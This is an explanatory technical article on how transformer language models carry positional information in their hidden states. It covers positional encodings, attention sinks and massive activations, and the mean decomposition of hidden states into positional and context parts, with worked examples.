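# Separating position from context in the hidden states of transformers

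## Hidden states and the ways a transformer receives position

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, by letting each item draw information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. At every stage of its computation, a transformer holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each item in the sequence, called the item's hidden state. The hidden state must contain information about what the text says, and usually also about where the item stands in the text, since the same words in another order can mean something else. Researchers have tried to separate these two kinds of information, but their results are hard to judge without some idea of how a hidden state is computed and how position enters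 it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's open models, has 128,256 entries. An embedding table holds one learned vector for each entry, and the model looks up each token's first vector in this table. The length of these vectors, d, stays the same throughout the network. It was 512 in the original transformer and is several thousand in larger models.

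A stack of layers then updates the vectors one layer at a time. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write h_c,t for the hidden state of the token at position t in sequence c, with the layer number ℓ as a superscript. Layer 0 stands for the vectors that enter the first layer. Each layer consists of two blocks. The attention block carries information from token to token. The feed-forward block is a small network that works on each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received:

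h^(ℓ+½) = h^(ℓ) + Attention(Norm(h^(ℓ)))

h^(ℓ+1) = h^(ℓ+½) + FeedForward(Norm(h^(ℓ+½)))

Norm is a rescaling step that keeps the inputs to each block in a moderate range. Each block only adds to the hidden state, so at any depth the hidden state equals the token's first vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) writes out this sum in full. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Whatever an early block adds stays in the total until a later block adds its opposite, so a position signal that enters at the bottom can in principle still be present many layers up. The plain sum holds for models that normalise before each block, such as GPT-2 and Llama. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues and the text encoder BERT normalise after each addition, so each step also rescales the existing total.

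### Attention

Since the feed-forward block treats each position alone and identically, tokens can affect one another only through attention. An attention head multiplies each token's (normalised) hidden state by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update token t, the head takes the inner product of t's query with the key of every token, which gives one score per token. It then turns the scores into weights that sum to one and forms the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

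Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. Softmax replaces each score by its exponential and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by √dₖ is there because inner products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores would push nearly all the weight onto one token. A layer runs several heads side by side (the original had eight, each with keys of length 64) and joins their outputs through one more learned matrix.

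Models that generate text also need a causal mask, which adds minus infinity to the score of every later token before the softmax. Later tokens then get zero weight, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

The formula has no term for position. Without a mask, a head computes a weighted average over a set of tokens, which does not depend on their order. Shuffling the input therefore produces the same hidden states, shuffled in the same way, a property called permutation equivariance. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) gives the example of "123+456=" and "321+546=", which contain the same characters. A transformer with neither mask nor position signal must compute the same hidden state for the final equals sign in both and predict the same answer, although the right answers are 579 and 867.

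*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a causal mask removes this symmetry. For the last token in a text, this takes more than one layer. In the first layer, that token averages over everything before it without regard to order. But each earlier token averages over a different stretch of text in that layer, so from the second layer on, the earlier tokens' hidden states depend on what preceded them, and the order of the text affects the last token's hidden state.

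### Four ways of supplying position

The oldest method, absolute position embeddings, adds a vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer. The input is h^(0) = e + pₜ, where e depends only on the token and pₜ only on its position t, so position is an explicit part of the hidden state from the start. Vaswani and colleagues built pₜ from sines and cosines of t, with wavelengths from 2π to 10,000 · 2π. They also tried learning a separate vector for each position and got nearly identical results. BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, use learned vectors.

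ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, changes the attention scores instead of the embeddings. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. Each head has its own slope, fixed before training; with eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For a token ten places back, the steepest head subtracts 5 from the score, which divides the token's weight relative to the current token by about 150, while the shallowest subtracts 0.04, which reduces that weight by about 4%. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, uses ALiBi.

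Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues proposed in *RoFormer* (2021), also acts inside attention. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it about the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair turns by one radian per token, and each later pair turns more slowly than the one before. With the common base of 10,000 and heads of 128 numbers, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn. The Llama models use RoPE, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls it the predominant method.

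The fourth option is to supply no positional encoding. A text encoder without a causal mask then cannot detect token order, but a causal language model still can. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports on a 1.3-billion-parameter causal model trained this way on sequences of 1,024 tokens. A probe (a small predictor fitted to the hidden states) could estimate a token's absolute position, and the positional information built up over the first few layers. The paper conjectures that the mask lets the model estimate how many tokens each position can attend to.

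### Why rotary embeddings seem to leave no absolute position

The rotary method has a property that makes any talk of a "positional part" in a Llama model look odd at first. Let R(m) be the matrix that applies all the rotations for position m. *LeRoPE* (2026) derives the property from two facts about rotations. Turning by one angle and then by another equals turning by their sum, and the transpose of a rotation matrix is the same rotation backwards. Hence

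R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(−m)R(n) = R(n−m)

and the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

(R(m)q)ᵀ(R(n)k) = qᵀR(m)ᵀR(n)k = qᵀR(n−m)k

Position affects the score only through the offset n−m. A query at position 50 and a key at position 47 give the same score as they would at positions 1,050 and 1,047. The rotation also leaves unchanged the values, which attention adds to the residual stream. Press and colleagues therefore concluded that the outputs of each layer contain no explicit position information.

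One can prove more about a text that consists of one repeated token, a case considered in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Under rotary embeddings, ALiBi or no encoding, every position starts with the same vector and therefore has the same value vector. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights, so the hidden states are still identical after the first layer and, by induction, after every later layer. The argument fails for GPT-2 because pₜ differs between positions, so the starting vectors differ too.

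The proof assumes identical values, but values differ in ordinary text. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, find traces of absolute position in the attention patterns of rotary models. This is consistent with the identity above, which covers only one inner product with the query and key held fixed. The causal mask and the layers below may already have added absolute position to that query and key.

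### Cosine similarity, singular values and PCA

Hidden states have too many coordinates to look at directly, so studies of their geometry rely on a few standard summaries. One is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

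A collection of vectors can be pictured as a swarm of midges in a corridor. The swarm spreads ten metres or so along the corridor, one metre across it and ten centimetres up and down. Each midge has three coordinates, but its position along the corridor is almost enough to locate it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions from the points alone. It moves the centre of the swarm to the origin, picks the direction in which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A PCA plot shows the points projected onto the plane of the first two directions.

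The singular values measure the spread. If the vectors form the rows of a matrix, the square of the first singular value is the sum of their squared coordinates along the best single direction. The square of the second is the same sum for the next direction, and all the squares add up to the total squared length of the vectors. For the midges, the singular values are in the ratio 10 to 1 to 0.1, so the first direction accounts for 99% of the total. When a few singular values are large and the rest are tiny, the vectors lie close to a space of few dimensions, however many coordinates they have. If a study computes singular values without first moving the centre to the origin, the leading direction often points mostly from the origin towards the average vector, so the results depend on whether the study centred its data.

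### Attention sinks and massive activations

Two irregularities in trained transformers can distort all of these summaries, as well as averages. The first is the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and attributed the effect to the softmax. Because the weights must sum to one, a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and under a causal mask the first tokens are available to nearly every query. When they replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, Llama-2-13B still attended to them and predicted the text almost as well as before. Gu and colleagues found that the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average in 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in Llama 3 8B.

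Massive activations are the second irregularity. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of values in the hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B the largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. It occurs in one of two fixed coordinates of the first token, or of the first full stop or line break, and varies by only about 5% from text to text. In GPT-2 only the first token has such values. At the start of a text, massive activations are caused much more by the position than by the word. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, over 98% of the items in each model developed them.

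Tokens with massive activations are very often sinks too, and in existing models the spike helps to produce the sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the feed-forward output that creates the spike in Llama 3 8B, and the sink disappeared. But this link is not necessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an additional normalisation step after each block, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left sinks almost as common.

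The size of the spikes is the main problem when averaging hidden states. A single value of 2,600 in a text of 512 tokens adds about 5 to the average in its coordinate, which is about 25 times the median magnitude. Averaging over many texts does not help, because the spike appears at the same position with nearly the same value in each text. Spikes also distort singular values. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the square of the first singular value of a text's hidden states is at least the squared length of the first token's vector. If that squared length is nine times the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors, at least 90% of the total squared length lies along a single direction, and the hidden states look one-dimensional even if the remaining tokens' vectors are spread across hundreds of dimensions.

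At the input of GPT-2, the position and content parts of a hidden state are easy to identify because the model has just added them together. One layer later, the sum has passed through a softmax and a feed-forward network, neither of which treats the two parts separately. Rotary models don't add a position vector even at the input. In later layers, any division of a hidden state into position and content therefore has to come from the hidden states themselves, for instance by averaging them over many texts at a fixed position.

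## Splitting a hidden state by averaging

Suppose a researcher runs several thousand texts of equal length through a model and arranges the hidden states of one layer in a table, with a row for each text, a column for each position and a vector in each cell. Song and Zhong split each vector into four parts using only the averages of the rows, the columns and the whole table. Later studies have adopted this split or a shorter version.

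### The four terms

Let C be the number of texts, or sequences, and T the number of positions. For one layer, the mean decomposition is

h_c,t = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_c,t

where

μ = (1/CT) Σ_c Σ_t h_c,t

pos_t = (1/C) Σ_c h_c,t − μ

ctx_c = (1/T) Σ_t h_c,t − μ

resid_c,t = h_c,t − μ − pos_t − ctx_c

The global mean μ is the average of all the vectors. The positional mean pos_t is the average vector at position t minus the global mean, and the context mean ctx_c is the average vector of sequence c minus the global mean. The residual is the hidden state minus these three terms. The four terms add up to the hidden state by construction, even if the vectors are random numbers, so the split is no evidence that a model represents position and content separately.

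Statisticians call this arithmetic two-way analysis of variance. A typical use is a field trial with several fertilisers and several levels of watering. Each yield is the sum of an overall average, a fertiliser effect, a watering effect and a remainder. With several plots for each combination, researchers can divide the remainder into interaction (a fertiliser that works only on wet soil) and chance differences between plots. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* applies the same averaging to recordings from neurons, with time, stimulus and decision as the factors and repeated trials for each combination. The table of hidden states has only one vector per cell. It has no chance variation, since a model computes the same hidden states each time it reads the same text, but the residual combines everything specific to one token in one text.

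Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, split the hidden state into two parts. Their positional vector is the plain average at position t, which equals μ + pos_t, and their semantic vector is the hidden state minus that average, which equals ctx_c + resid_c,t. They estimate the averages from 32,000 samples of training text and apply the split to queries, keys, values and layer outputs. The semantic vector includes everything that differs between texts at a given position, whether or not it relates to meaning, so "non-positional part" is a more accurate name.

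Both papers call the set of all pos_t the positional basis. The set is not a basis in the linear-algebra sense, because the positional means always sum to zero and are therefore linearly dependent.

### An example with six vectors

A small example has two sequences, three positions and hidden states with two coordinates. Sequence 1 has the hidden states (4,3), (5,3), (6,3), and sequence 2 has (4,−1), (5,−1), (6,−1). The global mean is (5,1). With it subtracted, the positional means are (−1,0), (0,0) and (1,0), and the context means are (0,2) and (0,−2). All six residuals are zero; for instance, (4,3) = (5,1) + (−1,0) + (0,2). Position changes only the first coordinate and context only the second, so the positional means are at right angles to the context means.

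If the last vector of sequence 1 changes from (6,3) to (6,6), the global mean becomes (5,1.5) and the context means become (0,2.5) and (0,−2.5). The other terms are as follows.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, sequence 1 | (4,3) | (5,3) | (6,6) |
| Hidden states, sequence 2 | (4,−1) | (5,−1) | (6,−1) |
| Positional means | (−1,−0.5) | (0,−0.5) | (1,1) |
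| Residuals, sequence 1 | (0,−0.5) | (0,−0.5) | (0,1) |
| Residuals, sequence 2 | (0,0.5) | (0,0.5) | (0,−1) |

The step from position 2 to position 3 is now (1,3) in sequence 1 and (1,0) in sequence 2. Both sequences share the same positional means, which therefore can't reproduce both steps. The step between the positional means is the average, (1,1.5), and the residuals account for the difference, with opposite signs in the two sequences. Sequence 2 now has residuals even though none of its vectors changed. The positional means at positions 1 and 2 also moved, although the hidden states there stayed the same, because each positional mean is measured relative to μ, which changed. One unusual vector therefore affects the whole decomposition, which matters a good deal when the hidden states contain massive activations.

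### Squared lengths add up, whatever the angles

By definition, the positional means sum to zero over the positions and the context means sum to zero over the sequences. The residuals sum to zero along every row and down every column. From this it follows that squared lengths add up. Expanding the squared length of h_c,t − μ gives the squared lengths of the three remaining terms plus twice their inner products, and the inner products vanish when summed over the table:

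Σ_c Σ_t pos_t · ctx_c = (Σ_t pos_t) · (Σ_c ctx_c) = 0

Σ_c Σ_t pos_t · resid_c,t = Σ_t pos_t · (Σ_c resid_c,t) = 0

The inner products of context means and residuals cancel in the same way. Hence

Σ_c Σ_t |h_c,t − μ|² = C Σ_t |pos_t|² + T Σ_c |ctx_c|² + Σ_c Σ_t |resid_c,t|²

In the altered example, the positional term is 2 × (1.25 + 0.25 + 2) = 7, the context term is 3 × (6.25 + 6.25) = 37.5, and the residuals contribute 3, for a total of 47.5. Subtracting (5, 1.5) from each of the six vectors and adding up the squared lengths of the results gives the same total. Position accounts for 15% of it, context for 79% and the residuals for 6%.

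The squared lengths add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem, even when position and context are not at right angles. In the altered example, the cosine similarity of pos_3 and ctx_1 is 0.71, that of pos_1 and ctx_1 is −0.45, and that of pos_2 and ctx_1 is −1, which means they point in exactly opposite directions. The three inner products with ctx_1 are 2.5, −1.25 and −1.25, which sum to zero. This cancellation happens in every table, so the average inner product of positional and context means is zero for any model, trained or not. Only the individual cosines, or their absolute values, carry information about geometry, and they have to be measured. The distinction matters in practice, because in the neural recordings in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* the squared lengths also add up, yet the directions that encode different factors are sometimes far from orthogonal.

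The identity also requires a balanced table, with the same number of observations in every cell. The same paper gives a toy example with two factors that each have two values. The two coordinates are uncorrelated in each of the parts, and also in the data when all four combinations are equally common. With 10 observations for two of the combinations and 100 for the other two, the data show a correlation of 0.8. Mixing long and short documents would be the equivalent mistake with text. The averages at late positions would come only from long documents, so any difference in content between long and short documents would appear as an effect of position. Cutting all sequences to the same length avoids this.

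### Estimating the means from real text

Song and Zhong average over about 6,400 sequences of 512 tokens, or some 3.3 million hidden states per layer. They leave out the first token and the final layer.

The researcher leaves the first token out of the averages because of its massive activation. In a coordinate that is otherwise close to zero, LLaMA2-7B's spike of 2,600 would raise the global mean to about 5, so the positional mean would be about 2,595 at position 1 and about −5 at each of the other 511 positions. The first token would account for 99.8% of the summed squared length of the positional means in that coordinate, and would shift the other means by an amount unrelated to the hidden states at those positions. The context means would not be affected, since every text has the same spike. The token has to stay in the model's input, because otherwise the next token would become the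 first one and develop the spike itself.

The final layer is also a special case because its hidden states go, after one more normalisation, to the matrix that scores every vocabulary item as the next token. Training therefore acts directly on their geometry, so a pattern there may come more from the prediction task than from how the model carries position from layer to layer.

The average over a sample of texts differs from the average over all possible texts. If the hidden states at position t typically lie a distance s from their true mean, the average over C independent sequences typically misses that mean by s/√C, which is s/80 for 6,400 sequences. This error is about 1% of the positional mean's length if that length is s, and about 12% if it is s/10. Halving the error takes four times as many sequences. The sequences also need to be independent, so twenty windows from one book reduce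 the error less than one window from each of twenty books.

Sampling error also makes the squared length of an estimated positional mean too large, by about s²/C on average, because random errors lengthen a vector more often than they shorten it. Even a model with no positional part would yield small non-zero positional means. These would point in many directions and make the positional part look higher-dimensional than it is. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) correct for this by splitting the observations into two halves, computing the means in each half separately, and taking the inner product of the two estimates in place of the squared length of one. The errors in the two halves are independent and cancel on average, so a component that does not exist comes out near zero. The correction mattered more for their data than for Song and Zhong's. Houghton and colleagues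 averaged hidden states by word and grammatical class, with a median of only 15 to 19 occurrences per cell, so the noise left in each average was about as large as some of the effects they wanted to measure.

Spikes can still appear after the first token is removed, because in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break has them too. If that token falls on position 20 in 3% of the sequences, it adds 0.03 × 2,600 = 78 to the average at position 20. With 6,400 sequences, the sampling error of that contribution alone is about 5. The positional means would then partly reflect how long first sentences tend to be. Houghton and colleagues limit the effect of oversized coordinates by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before averaging. This rescales all four terms in the same way, so they still sum to the rescaled hidden state. But it changes their lengths and the angles between them,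 so results with and without the rescaling are not directly comparable.

### When content varies with position

Averaging at a fixed position removes content only if the content is, on average, the same at every position. The input of GPT-2, a token's vector plus the position vector pₜ, shows what happens otherwise. The positional mean is then

pos_t = (pₜ − average of p) + (ēₜ − ē)

where ēₜ is the average token vector at position t and ē is the average over all positions. The second bracket is content. It disappears if every token is equally common at every position.

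If every sequence starts at the beginning of a document, the positional means also reflect how documents open. News reports, for example, open with a place and an agency, and emails with a greeting. If "Reuters" is the fifth token in a tenth of the sequences but rare elsewhere, pos_5 contains about a tenth of the vector for "Reuters". Such oddities at single positions are easy to spot. Slower changes, such as from introductions that name many people to later paragraphs full of pronouns, are harder to notice because they would make the positional means drift gradually, much as a real position signal might. The usual remedy is to cut the sequences from random places in long documents. In GPT-2, the positional means can be checked at layer 0, where they should match the position vectors stored in the model, up to a constant shift and sampling error.

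Artificial tasks can make the problem impossible to solve, even with more data. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* trains small models to reverse strings of digits, with inputs such as "rev(8502251258017069)=". If all the inputs have this length, six of the 22 positions hold the same character every time. The average at position 1 is then the average vector for an "r" at the start of a string, so averaging can't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position.

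Even with random windows, the amount of preceding context varies with position. A token at position 500 has 499 tokens before it, so the model has more information to use than at position 5. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures this effect in three experiments with models that must infer the task from the input. It computes the share of hidden-state variance that the task and the current token leave unexplained. This share falls as the context grows, and it is smaller in later layers. Part of a positional mean may therefore reflect how much the model has been able to infer by that point. For ordinary text, it is hard to say whether this should count as position, since a token at position 500 always has 499 tokens of context.

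### What the residual contains

The residual contains the identity of the token, so it is far from noise, despite its name. At the input of GPT-2, with randomly cut texts, the context mean of a sequence is the average of its token vectors minus the average over all texts, which roughly summarizes the words the sequence uses. Whatever distinguishes "river" from "of" within the same text is in the residual. A layer with a small context mean can therefore still hold a lot of content, because the full content includes both the context mean and the residual.

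Some kinds of position end up in the residual as well. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the hidden states after layer 2 separately for each character count. The 150 averages lay close to a curve in a six-dimensional subspace that captured 95% of their variance. Averaging by token position would have missed this signal almost entirely, because token 200 may fall at the third character of a line in one text and at the sixtieth in another, so the signal cancels. Some of it would leak into the positional means only near the very start of a text, where token position and character count rise together. Position within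 a sentence or a paragraph would also end up mostly in the residual, for the same reason.

Averaging by character count also has a version of the balance problem. A count of 140 can occur only in the texts with the widest lines, so the average for 140 also includes whatever the model represents about wide lines.

Interactions between position and content also go into the residual. They are expected in any trained transformer because the softmax and the feed-forward network are non-linear. Houghton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with small networks trained on an artificial language in which word and grammatical class had strictly additive effects. Networks with a non-linear hidden layer still developed a small interaction, which linear networks cannot do. The interaction was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

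The figures for real language cover words and grammatical classes (such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb), where each cell has enough occurrences to separate the interaction from the effect of the particular sentence. Across six pretrained models, the interaction made up less than 1% of the word-and-class structure at layer 0 and between 5% and 24% by the final layer. The effects of word and class were almost orthogonal to each other, but 7% to 24% of the interaction lay in the space they span, compared with at most 6% for a random space of the same size. The algebra allows the same overlap with position, because the residuals can point in the same directions as the positional means even though their inner products with those means sum to zero over the table.

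### Position without a positional mean

A model can also hold positional information while every positional mean is zero. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a causal transformer with random weights and no positional encoding, given random input vectors with mean zero. The weights are small, so attention is almost even, and the attention output at position m is roughly an average of m independent vectors. Its mean is zero at every position, but its variance is proportional to 1/m. With the paper's settings (768 coordinates, weights with a standard deviation of 0.02), the variance of a coordinate after the attention block is 0.0004 + 0.094/m, which makes the vector at position 1 about 13 times as long as the one at position 512. A small classifier could estimate a token's position from the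 hidden states of such a model, and did better with more layers. In the mean decomposition, the positional part would be zero, and all of this information would fall into the context means and residuals. In a model trained on real text, the variance still fell with position in the lowest layer, but higher layers deviated from the formula.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* describes a related signal, the similarity of neighbouring hidden states within one text. If attention is uniform and the incoming vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the output at position 10 averages ten vectors, and the output at position 11 averages the same ten plus one more. The cosine similarity of these two outputs is √(10/11), or about 0.95, while that of the outputs at positions 10 and 40 is √(10/40), or 0.5. The paper measures this pattern by how often the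 nearer of two earlier tokens is also the more similar one. In untrained models on the reversal task, this share rose from 0.49 at the input, which is chance level, to 0.97 after one layer. In trained models, it was 0.91 after the first layer and 0.83 after the last. Because the pattern depends on similarities between tokens in the same text, it can be strong even when the vectors average to zero over many texts.

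If the text is cut at random and the positional means clearly exceed the sampling error, hidden states depend on position. Means close to zero are weaker evidence that they don't, because position may still be present in the lengths of the vectors or in the similarities between them.

### Presence and use

Later layers might not use the positional mean, even if it is large and precisely estimated. To find out, researchers have to alter the mean and see whether the model's output changes.

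Dong and colleagues did this with variants of TinyLlama, an open 1.1-billion-parameter model. In the variant without positional encoding, deleting the positional means of the first four tokens inside attention raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.6 to more than 1,000. Deleting the semantic vectors of the same tokens raised it only to 8.2. The model evidently depends on the positional part of those tokens, but deletion also produces hidden states unlike those in training, which may cause some of the damage. A puzzling result from the rotary variant may be an example. Deleting the positional means of the first four tokens raised perplexity from 6.1 to more than 1,000, but deleting their whole positional vectors, which include the global mean, raised it only to 12.3.

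Gurnee and colleagues intervened more gently. In a text whose current line was 42 characters long, they subtracted the average vector for the true character count and added the average vector for another count. This changed where Claude 3.5 Haiku broke the line, even when they confined the swap to the six dimensions of the curve. Deleting those dimensions substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Since line breaking is the one behaviour that should depend on the character count, this is much better evidence that the model uses those dimensions than a general collapse would be.

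## The shape of the positional part: a smooth curve in few dimensions

Song and Zhong computed positional means for GPT-2 and BERT, which have learned position vectors, for BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, and for a small model trained on Shakespeare. The texts came from OpenWebText (web pages collected to imitate GPT-2's training data), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and GitHub (mostly program code). In a typical layer, the positional means lie near a smooth curve that takes up about a dozen dimensions, although the hidden states have 768 or 1,024 coordinates. How smooth the curve is and how many dimensions it takes up both depend on how they are measured.

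### Smoothness as a property of a table

The starting point is the normalised Gram matrix. One scales every positional mean to length one and takes the inner product of each pair:

G_t,t' = (pos_t · pos_t') / (|pos_t| |pos_t'|)

For 512 positions, the table contains 262,144 cosine similarities between positional means. It is smooth if neighboring entries are nearly equal, so that position 200 is about as similar to position 300 as to position 301. Independent random vectors do not give a smooth table, because the entries drop from one on the diagonal to nearly zero right beside it. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the positional means, so smoothness here describes only their directions.

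To attach a number to this, Song and Zhong use the two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG compression. It rewrites the table as a sum of wave patterns. The waves in one direction are

f_k(t) ∝ cos(πk(t − ½)/T), k = 0, 1, 2, …, T − 1

Here f_0 is constant, f_1 makes half an oscillation over the whole text, f_2 makes a full one, and so on. Each pattern in the table is a product f_j(t) f_k(t'), and its coefficient is

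Ĝ_j,k = Σ_t Σ_t' G_t,t' f_j(t) f_k(t')

When the waves are scaled to length one, their squared coefficients add up to the sum of the squared entries of the table. In GPT-2, the ten slowest waves account for more than 99% of this sum. In a 512-token text, the fastest of these ten has a wavelength of about 114 tokens.

For comparison, 512 independent random vectors with 768 coordinates would score about 1%. Positional means can't produce a table with the same value everywhere, which would trivially score 100% because it consists of the constant wave alone. They sum to zero, so each nonzero mean has a negative inner product with at least one other, and the table contains negative entries as well as the positive ones on its diagonal.

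A score of 99% is still easier to reach than it sounds, because it refers to the squared entries of the table, not the variance of the vectors. Suppose the positions go once round a circle that supplies two thirds of each vector's squared length, and the remaining third is independent noise in 768 dimensions. The low-frequency share is still about 99%, because the circle affects nearly all of the 262,144 entries, while the noise mostly affects the 512 on the diagonal and adds only small errors elsewhere. The GPT-2 figure is therefore good evidence that a smooth curve dominates the similarities between positions, but not that 99% of the positional part lies on that curve.

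### Why one curve can have a rank of 2 and a rank of 12

The rank of a set of vectors is the number of dimensions they span. It is uninformative for measured averages, because even slight noise spreads the vectors into every available dimension. Song and Zhong report two other measures instead.

ScreeNOT is a statistical method that treats the matrix of positional means as a low-rank signal plus noise. Noise alone produces many singular values that decline gradually, and a real direction is detectable only if its singular value is larger than these. Given an upper limit on the rank, ScreeNOT estimates the noise level from the singular values and chooses the cutoff that should give the smallest squared error when the singular values below it are set to zero. The rank estimate is the number of singular values above the cutoff. Song and Zhong's estimates are about 10 to 13.

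The stable rank is simpler:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. It is the reciprocal of the share of the total squared length that lies along the leading direction. Points on a straight line through the origin have a stable rank of 1, and points spread evenly around a circle have a stable rank of 2. For 512 independent random vectors in 768 dimensions it would be about 155. GPT-2's positional means come out near 2, so roughly half of their squared length lies along one direction.

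The two estimates differ by a factor of five or six, but both can be right. Suppose a curve's squared singular values halve at each step (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). They add up to 2, so the stable rank is 2. The first direction has 50% of the total, the first three have 87.5%, and the twelfth has 0.024%. If noise makes up a few per cent of the total and is spread evenly over hundreds of directions, each noisy direction has even less than the twelfth. The twelfth therefore stands out from the noise, and ScreeNOT counts it the same as the first.

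ScreeNOT therefore estimates how many directions are detectable, while the stable rank measures how concentrated the vectors are. The number of detectable directions also depends on the amount of data. In the halving example, four times as many texts would cut the squared noise to a quarter and raise about two more directions above the cutoff, but the stable rank would hardly change. So the 12 is not a fixed property of GPT-2, unlike its hidden size of 768.

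The stable rank has a limitation too. It is 2 for both a flat circle and the halving curve, although the circle fits in a plane and the halving curve does not fit exactly in any small number of dimensions. But it is more sensitive to noise than the low-frequency share. In the noisy circle example, the stable rank rises from 2 to 3 while the low-frequency share stays at 99%.

### The spiral, and BERT's exception

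Song and Zhong project GPT-2's positional means onto the first two principal components and get a spiral in which neighbouring positions lie next to each other. The plot alone is weak evidence of anything beyond smoothness, because many smooth curves look like arcs or spirals after PCA. BERT's plot is also roughly circular, but the path from one position to the next is less regular.

The spiral has only a limited resemblance to the fixed encoding of the original transformer, which consists of sines and cosines and therefore of circles. In a version of that encoding with 768 coordinates, the fastest of the 384 sine-cosine pairs completes about 81 turns in 512 tokens. About a third of the pairs complete more than four turns, and about half complete less than one. Every pair has the same amplitude, so the fast circles contribute as much to the squared length as the slow ones, and the variation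 spans well over a hundred dimensions. By contrast, three dimensions account for about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's learned position vectors.

In the fixed encoding, the similarity of two positions depends only on their distance, so positions 1 and 5 are as similar as positions 401 and 405. OpenAI's GPT-2 models instead place the earliest positions further apart than later ones, which may mean that telling positions 1 and 5 apart matters more than telling 401 and 405 apart.

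BERT's stored position vectors are also irregular. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (Wang and Chen, 2020) compares the input vectors for the first 512 positions in BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a text encoder with BERT's architecture and a revised training procedure) with the fixed encoding. Cosine similarities between positions show clear periodic bands for GPT-2 and the fixed encoding. In BERT, each vector resembles those of nearby positions, with no recognisable pattern at longer range. BERT's similarities also show a visible break at position 128, which Wang and Chen attribute to its training, first on sequences of 128 tokens and later on sequences of 512. A sudden break is hard to build from slow waves, so it would lower the low-frequency share wherever it persists in the hidden states.

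They also fitted a linear regression to predict the position from the vector, and tested it on positions left out of the fit. They trained another linear classifier to predict which of two positions comes first.

| Position vectors | Average error in predicted position (tokens) | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Fixed sines and cosines | 0.0 | 5.08% |

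Wang and Chen attribute the gap to the training tasks. An encoder fills in a missing word using the words on both sides, so it can often rely on the nearest ones and needs little more than local position. GPT-2 predicts each word from earlier words only. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because RoBERTa has the same kind of task as BERT and a much smaller error. Wang and Chen suspected that RoBERTa's larger training batches caused the difference. A simplified RoBERTa they trained with small batches had a similarity table much like BERT's, but without the break at 128.

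The fixed encoding's perfect score shows that regression error and rank measure different things. Its slowest sine rises almost in a straight line from 0 to about 0.05 over 512 positions, so a regression can read the position from it, even though that coordinate has less than a thousandth of the variance of a fast one. Position can therefore be easy to decode from a direction that has almost no effect on measures of geometry, and the low stable rank of GPT-2's positional means does not show how useful the small remaining directions are.

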